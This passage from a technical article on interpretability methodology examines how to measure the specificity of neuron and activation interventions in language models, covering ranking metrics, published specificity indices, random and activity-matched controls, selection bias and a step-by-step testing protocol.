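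This matters most when a ranking is used to test for side effects. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* tested whether its wedding vector damaged a GPT-2 model's general knowledge. The researchers used 29,774 sentences with a missing fact and measured how often the right word was among the model's top k predictions, for various k. This is a hit rate, although they label it P@K. The vector barely changed the hit rate, and they concluded that it had a negligible effect on off-target probabilities.

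The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the right words mostly kept their places in the ranking. Halving every logit would not change this kind of hit rate at any k, but it would greatly reduce the model's confidence in its answers. The same vector had a strong effect at the best layer, where more than 90% of the steered texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. It also improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings and left their quality about the same on other sentences. This comparison of predictions uses perplexity, which depends on probabilities, so it is better evidence of limited side effects than the hit rate.

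### Two published indices

Recent studies have built specificity into a single score, but for groups of neurons and from test results rather than token probabilities. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for MLP neurons in Llama 2 7B that the model needs for one language in particular. They set a group of neurons to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, counting any improvement as a drop of zero. Let *D* be the drop in the target language, *M* the largest drop in any other language, and *S* the original accuracy in the target language. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their LangSpec-F1 is

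"precision" = *D* / (*D* + *M*)

"recall" = *D* / *S*

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × "precision" × "recall" / ("precision" + "recall")

This "precision" is a ratio of performance drops. It doesn't use rankings or tokens, and is unrelated to precision at k despite the shared name.

The best result on these tests came from neurons chosen for Vietnamese. Zeroing them cut accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3% in Vietnamese, from 45.8% to 35.2% in English and from 34.7% to 28.2% in Chinese. "Precision" is 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, "recall" is 14.9 / 37.2 = 0.40, and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47. All three tests offer four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Measured from that level, the neurons look less specific to Vietnamese than the raw drops suggest, because the model lost all of its above-chance accuracy in Vietnamese but also about half in English and two thirds in Chinese.

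The results for Chinese show that the ratio can be high even when effects are small. An older method, which selects neurons by how often they are active, produced a drop of 0.6 points in Chinese and slight improvements in the other two languages, so its "precision" is nearly 1 for an effect that could easily be noise. The combined score is still only 0.03 because the "recall" is low, which is why the measure includes both parts. The neurons that Le and Li's method selected for Chinese scored 0.08, while a random group of the same size scored 0.15, which contradicts their statement that their method beats the random baseline in every setting.

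Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, use a logarithm of a ratio, the Intervention Specificity Index (ISI):

ISI = max{0, log[*T* / (*G* + 0.01)]}

Here *T* is the average relative drop in accuracy on tests of the target skill, and *G* is the same average for general tests. Improvements again count as zero. The 0.01 keeps the ratio finite when the general tests show no drop, and it caps the index at log 100, or 4.6.

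To find neurons for programming in Qwen3 4B, the researchers ranked neurons by how consistently each one contributed to its layer's output on a set of Python problems. They then zeroed the top five in every MLP layer. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 74.3% on that set and from 83.5% to 0% on a second set of Python problems. These are relative drops of 0.10 and 1, and *T* is their average, 0.55. On four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the average drop was 0.02. The index is log(0.55 / 0.03) = 2.91, the highest of the methods compared.

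The second set produces most of this score. If it had dropped only as much as the first, the index would be 1.17. The model can still program, since it solves 74% of one set of Python problems, so its fall to exactly zero on a similar set may reflect something narrower, perhaps a change in how it formats its answers. The index can also give very different results the same value. A 5% drop on the target with no general damage and a total loss of the target skill with a 19% drop on everything else both score log 5. Reporting *T* and *G* beside the index would distinguish these cases.

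Wang's team also measured the divergence between the original and altered models on three kinds of text. They first excluded neurons that ranked highly on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then zeroed the top 1% of programming neurons in each MLP layer. The average divergence was 0.58 on Python problems, 0.22 on mathematics problems and 0.02 on WikiText-2. The effect on programming was therefore 29 times as large as the effect on Wikipedia text, but only 2.6 times as large as the effect on mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is more informative, because the selection had already removed the neurons most likely to affect WikiText-2, and using off-target text that an intervention was designed to spare can inflate a specificity ratio.

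### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it detects | What it leaves out | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | How much more or less often the model would produce a token | Large relative changes in unlikely tokens | Untouched tokens fall when others rise; tokens that were already fairly likely seem most affected |
| Change in log-probability or logit | Relative change, in the same order on any one prompt | Whether the token is ever likely enough to matter | Flattening seems to promote any unlikely category |
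| Change in logit difference | The shift between two chosen tokens | Every other token | The reference token moves, or both logits shrink |
| On-target to off-target ratio | How concentrated the change is | The size of the effect | Off-target change is close to zero; the off-target set is an easy one |
| Divergence, all tokens | Any change in the output | Which tokens changed, and in which direction | The intended effect counts as a side effect |
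| Divergence, predicted tokens left out | Disturbance among the other tokens | The intended effect | The predicted set omits tokens the neuron really promotes |
| Precision at k, final ranking | Whether predicted tokens reach the top | Shifts in probability that leave the order alone | The tokens were at the top before the intervention |
| Precision at k, change ranking | Which tokens gain or lose most | The size of the change | Flattening or a shift towards rare tokens imitates a specific effect |
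| LangSpec-F1 | A group's effect on one language compared with the worst-affected other | Individual tokens and neurons; improvements | Accuracy starts close to the level of guessing |
| Intervention Specificity Index | A group's effect on one skill compared with general tests | Individual tokens and neurons; improvements | One test collapses and dominates the average |

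## Controls, selection and repeatability

Suppose that boosting the month neuron raises the logits of months more than those of comparison words with the same starting probability. This supports the neuron's description only if a different intervention would not have had the same effect. Luck may also account for much of the result if the researchers found the neuron by searching thousands of neurons for the largest effect on the same prompts.

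### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons from the same layer | Any neuron at this depth would have the same effect | The chosen neuron may simply be more active than most |
| Neurons matched for activity | Any equally active neuron would have the same effect | The neuron may do the same thing on every prompt, whatever its content |
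| The same neuron scored against another neuron's label | The intervention would confirm many labels | One label's words may be easier to promote than the other's |
| A random direction of equal size | Any push of this size would change the output as much | Most random directions favour no group of words, so this control is easy to beat |
| Prompts not used to choose the neuron | The effect was an accident of the prompts used in the search | The neuron may work only on prompts of that type |

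Swapping labels works best in both directions, with each neuron tested on both categories. Suppose boosting the month neuron raises month logits by 1.5 and river logits by 0.4, while boosting a river neuron raises month logits by 0.6 and river logits by 1.2. Months gain 1.1 more than rivers with the month neuron and 0.6 less with the river neuron, a difference of 1.7. If both neurons only flattened the distribution by the same amount, this difference would be zero, even if months rose a great deal each time.

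Boosting a neuron's activation by δ adds δ times its output vector to the residual stream. One control adds a random vector of the same length instead. In a residual stream of 1,536 numbers, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given token's unembedding vector, so it hardly favours any word. Another neuron's output vector, scaled to the same length, is a stricter control because training has shaped it to affect the model.

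### A worked design

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used most of these controls on models that accept speech as well as text. The models received recordings or transcripts of people describing a picture, and chose between "cognitively healthy" and "cognitively impaired". For each answer, the researchers took recordings that the model had classified correctly and confidently, and selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons with the largest increase in activation frequency for that answer over the other. The sets contained 2,211 to 23,592 neurons. The researchers then zeroed each set on recordings of other people and measured the change in the log-odds of "impaired" against "healthy".

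Each selected set had 20 random sets for comparison, with the same number of neurons in every layer. The test asks whether the selected set's effect *x* is unusual among the effects of the *K* control sets, which have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*:

*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* × √(1 + 1/*K*))

With 20 control sets, *t* must exceed about 2.09 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, before correcting for multiple tests. Seven of 24 selected sets were significant after correction. In one model, Kimi-Audio, zeroing a set of "healthy" neurons changed 88% of correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets.

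The selection favours neurons with particular levels of activity, and random sets do not match those levels. For each of the eight sets with the largest effects, the team drew 20 more control sets, matched within each layer for how often the neurons were active and for their average gate activation. The table shows six of the eight. Zeroing "healthy" neurons should raise the log-odds, and zeroing "impaired" neurons should lower them.

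| Model and input | Selected neurons | Change in log-odds | Activity-matched sets, mean ± standard deviation | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | Healthy | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o, speech | Impaired | −2.51 | −0.27 ± 0.95 | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o, speech and transcript | Impaired | −2.63 | −0.64 ± 0.86 | Yes |
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | Healthy | +1.60 | +0.05 ± 0.60 | Yes |
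| Kimi-Audio, speech | Healthy | +0.79 | +0.15 ± 0.41 | No |
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | Impaired | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 | No |

For the third row, *t* is (−2.63 + 0.64) / (0.86 × 1.025), or about −2.3, a much narrower margin than a comparison with zero would give. The set in the last row had passed against random neurons, but zeroing equally active neurons in the same model usually had a larger effect in the opposite direction, so the researchers did not count it as a success. Six of the eight sets passed this control.

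A control can average near zero and still often have large effects. The team also pushed the selected neurons up or down instead of zeroing them, and compared the effects with those of equal-sized pushes to random neurons. In Kimi-Audio, one push to the selected neurons changed the log-odds by 1.25, while the random pushes averaged 0.01. The random pushes varied so much that neither this result nor any of the other 20 was significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for these neurons therefore comes from the ablations.

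Zhao and colleagues ran a version of the label swap in which they asked the models whether the speaker was male or female. Six of the seven sets they tested changed none of these decisions. The models gave one answer almost all of the probability, so the decisions were hard to change and the log-odds are more informative. For five of the seven sets, the log-odds stayed within the range of the random sets.

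Even a set that passes all these controls may not do what its label suggests. For the four strongest sets, adding the same constant to every recording's log-odds accounted for 61% to 91% of the effect, measured by squared changes. The neurons mainly pushed the model towards one answer regardless of who was speaking, and did much less to separate healthy speakers from impaired ones.

### Neurons that do the same thing on every prompt

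Yavuz found a clearer case of this in Qwen3 0.6B, using ten two-choice questions about capital cities. He selected 12 neurons by their effect when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 cut the correct answer's lead in logits by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones, where the cut was 24%.

He then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from values of around 2.5. The model depended on their signal, but there was no sign that it contained anything about Paris or Stockholm. A description such as "promotes Paris" could have passed the random-neuron control and the test on new prompts, even though the neurons supported any other answer equally.

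Patching from an unrelated prompt is a useful additional control. In Yavuz's experiments with the *Lion King* question and similar ones, patching random neurons never switched the answer, but patching the selected neurons with values from an unrelated question typically removed 85% to 92% of the correct answer's lead. Much of the original effect therefore came from disrupting the correct answer, and this disruption did not require the activations for "Simba".

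### The hallucination neurons

A control is useful only if researchers report its effect and compare the main result with it. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier claim that a few MLP neurons both predict and cause hallucinations (answers that facts do not support). They collected questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by neuron activity. For Gemma 3 4B on general trivia, the classifier used nine of 348,160 neurons. The team multiplied these neurons' activations by 0 or 2 and measured accuracy on 500 other questions, with five random seeds.

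| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons × 0 | Selected neurons × 2 | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, general trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the selected neurons significantly lowers accuracy and that suppressing random neurons does not reproduce the effect. But in Gemma, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from suppressing the selected neurons. The difference of 1.0 point is five questions out of 500.

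Their significance test does not address this gap. They compared the suppressed and unchanged models using McNemar's test, which checks whether more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and obtained a *p*-value below 0.001 for Gemma. This is evidence that suppressing the neurons has an effect, but not that it has a larger effect than suppressing nine others.

Zhao's team showed that tests across individual prompts can mislead. When they compared random sets of neurons with one another, recording by recording, 75% to 95% of the comparisons were statistically significant. Any two sets of neurons affect a model slightly differently, and a test with enough prompts will detect the difference. To find out whether the selected neurons are special, researchers must compare their effect with the spread of effects from many other sets.

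Cavus's team give a single figure for the random neurons, without a spread. If it were the average of 20 random sets, the gap in Gemma would be significant by the formula above only if their standard deviation were below about 0.5 percentage points. Such a small spread is doubtful given the MedGemma result, where suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points and suppressing the selected neurons lowered it by 0.9. The data are compatible with a small specific effect in Gemma, but they do not establish one.

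If the neurons caused hallucinations, removing them should also have made answers more accurate, but accuracy fell. The researchers had kept every neuron with a non-zero weight in the classifier, whether its activity predicted wrong answers or right ones, so it was unclear whether removing them all should raise or lower accuracy. They acknowledge that they did not test general abilities and cannot rule out general damage.

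### Choosing the best of many neurons

The 1.5-billion-parameter model described earlier has 250,880 neurons. Suppose none of them affects months, and chance differences between prompts add an error with a standard deviation of 0.02 logits to each measured effect. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of the 250,880 measurements will be about 4.6 standard deviations above zero, or 0.09 logits. That neuron's expected effect on new prompts is still zero, but a researcher who had tested only that neuron would consider the result overwhelming evidence of an effect.

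Real effects shrink too. If true effects vary around zero with standard deviation τ, measurement errors have standard deviation σ, and both follow bell curves, then

expected true effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When τ and σ are equal, a neuron selected for a measured effect of 0.09 has an expected true effect of 0.045. Using more prompts reduces σ and therefore the shrinkage. Researchers can measure the shrinkage directly by retesting the selected neurons on new prompts, provided that they don't also use those prompts to select neurons again.

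The same inflation occurs when researchers try several labels, strengths or values of k and report the best. A fair control repeats the whole search on data with no real effect. Zhao's team did this for their selection step by shuffling the labels "healthy" and "impaired" and reselecting neurons. The real labels produced larger overall differences in activation frequency than any shuffle, though the shuffled labels still selected some of the same neurons as the real ones.

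Selection can also be unstable. Cavus's team repeated their search on random resamples of the training data, and two resulting sets of neurons typically shared 45% to 69% of their combined members, depending on the dataset. Their classifier used a penalty that forces most weights to zero. When they replaced it with one that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons stayed near the top. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The original penalty makes the classifier choose almost arbitrarily among such neurons, so the one labeled a "hallucination neuron" may be no more important than several others.

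### Rankings that disagree

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked the same units both by correlation and by intervention. They gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and the models had to copy one of the two. The team first found the attention heads that mattered most, then ranked the individual coordinates of those heads' outputs. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, although they are not MLP neurons.

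The causal ranking ordered coordinates by how much zeroing each one lowered the correct answer's log-probability. The correlational ranking ordered them by information gain, which measures how much a coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about whether a prompt asks for network information or is an ordinary prompt. The two rankings put the same coordinate first in only one of the five models.

Kadir and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to redundancy. When coordinates are redundant, removing any one of them has less effect, but each still predicts the prompt type well. The rankings also differ in what they measure, since one compares different types of prompt and the other measures a change in one answer.

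The team also used single coordinates to detect prompts about network information, measuring success by AUC, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In one model, the top coordinate in both rankings reached 1.000, matching the whole head. In another, the best coordinate in the causal ranking reached only 0.665, while the whole head reached 1.000. On records from an independent source, whole-head detectors stayed at 0.971 or above, but single-coordinate detectors fell below 0.5 in three of the five models, so a coordinate that is reliable in one dataset can be misleading in another. These tests measured detection, so they do not show that the coordinates' causal effects also disappeared.

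Two causal rankings can also disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used two methods that estimate from gradients how much each MLP neuron contributes to an answer. On average, only 16% of the neurons selected for a task by at least one method were selected by both.

### Interventions trained for a large effect

Some methods learn which part of the model's state to replace instead of choosing among existing neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in the residual stream so that patching along it produces a desired answer. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examined why patching along such a direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state that contains it.

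The researchers compared patching the whole state with patching one direction learned by DAS, both at the last state before the output. In one example, Qwen2.5 0.5B read a movie review in which they had changed the adjective and the verb so that the model's answer should switch from "great" to "terrible". Patching the whole state shifted the log-odds exactly as far as changing the review itself, while patching the DAS direction shifted them three times as far. In the six small models they compared on this task, that factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

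Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if the state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole has an effect of 1, one part can have an effect of 3 only if the remaining parts contribute −2. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so training tends to find a direction whose effect the rest of the state normally opposes. When they trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. They conclude that a larger learned effect is not in itself stronger evidence that the direction represents the concept.

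Their experiments concern learned directions, but the same arithmetic applies to selecting MLP neurons. Suppose patching a whole layer of neurons raises a logit by 1, because some neurons raise it by 5 in total and the others lower it by 4. A researcher who patches only the helpful neurons will measure an effect up to five times that of the layer. Readers can see this difference if the researcher also reports the effect of patching the whole layer.

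### Whether a group recurs and is specific to its task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested groups of neurons for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, it identified the 10% of neurons with the highest estimated contribution. The group for that task contained the neurons that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

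These groups were fairly specific to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own group lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more, on average, than zeroing another task's group. When the researchers built groups from whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead, the difference was only 0.7 points. Zeroing a task's own group of neurons also lowered accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, by about half of the model's original accuracy. But zeroing the groups for one task, choosing which of two names completes a sentence, had no effect on accuracy.

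The neurons were much less consistent across examples than the heads and blocks, so a neuron that contributes strongly to one addition problem may contribute little to the next. The task's group covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks. Almost no neuron appeared in 85% of the examples.

These results changed little when the researchers replaced activations with their means instead of zero. The accuracy loss relative to random neurons stayed the same, and the difference between a task's own group and other groups rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points. Across pairs of tasks and groups, the accuracy losses from the two replacement methods had a correlation of 0.86. When the researchers chose neurons the other way, the correlation was 0.80. The accuracy loss relative to random neurons in the two Llama models then fell from about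 0.49 of the original accuracy to 0.36 and 0.39.

On Yavuz's capital questions, by contrast, zeroing the neurons had a large effect and mean ablation had almost none. The selection methods probably explain the difference. Yavuz chose neurons by their effect when zeroed, which can favour large, constant activations. The other researchers scored neurons by how much their activation differed between two versions of a prompt, multiplied by a gradient, so a neuron with constant activation would score zero.

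The neurons Yavuz selected for the *Lion King* question had similar effects on rephrasings of it but much weaker effects on questions about other subjects. Separate subsets of neurons that each switched the answer were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, compared with 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation on new questions.

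### From groups to single neurons

A group of neurons can have a large effect even if no single neuron has a noticeable one. In Zhao's experiment, 2,211 neurons in MiniCPM-o changed the log-odds by 2.63, an average of about 0.001 per neuron if their effects add up. Testing one of these neurons alone would probably not detect an effect.

Larger groups do not always have larger effects, either. When Zhao's team expanded the Kimi-Audio set from 0.5% to 1% of all neurons, its effect on the average probability of "impaired" fell from 27 to 6 percentage points. The added neurons must have offset most of the effect of the original ones. A group with no overall effect may likewise contain neurons with strong effects in opposite directions.

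Small groups allow firmer conclusions because researchers can test every member. In Yavuz's two-step questions, the combined effect of a subset was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Only about 1% of pairs departed clearly from simple addition. In 8 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the answer, one neuron was enough. To find such neurons, researchers must intervene on each neuron alone, then test the results on prompts not used in the search.

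### A protocol for one neuron

1. **Fix the prediction.** Write down the predicted tokens, the direction of the effect, the score and the value of k before running the test. Include a level at which the prediction would count as wrong.
2. **Split the prompts.** Use one set to find the neuron, describe it and choose settings, and another for the reported result. Put rephrasings of the same question in the same set.
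3. **Sweep the strength in both directions.** Start from the neuron's ordinary activation on each prompt, go down past zero and up to the highest value recorded on ordinary text, and mark anything beyond that range.
4. **Score by rank and by probability.** Report precision at k with its chance level, and the change in the predicted tokens' logits relative to matched comparison tokens.
5. **Compare with controls.** Apply the same sweep to random and activity-matched neurons, other neurons' labels, and random directions of equal size. Show the spread of each control's effects. With 20 controls, the lowest *p*-value that ranking alone can give is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a study of many neurons needs more controls or a formula like the one above.
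6. **Report intervals across neurons.** If 60 of 100 randomly chosen neurons pass, the 95% interval for the pass rate is about 50% to 69%. Adding prompts makes each neuron's result more precise but does not replace testing more neurons. If the 100 were the best candidates from a search, the interval applies only to neurons found by the same search.
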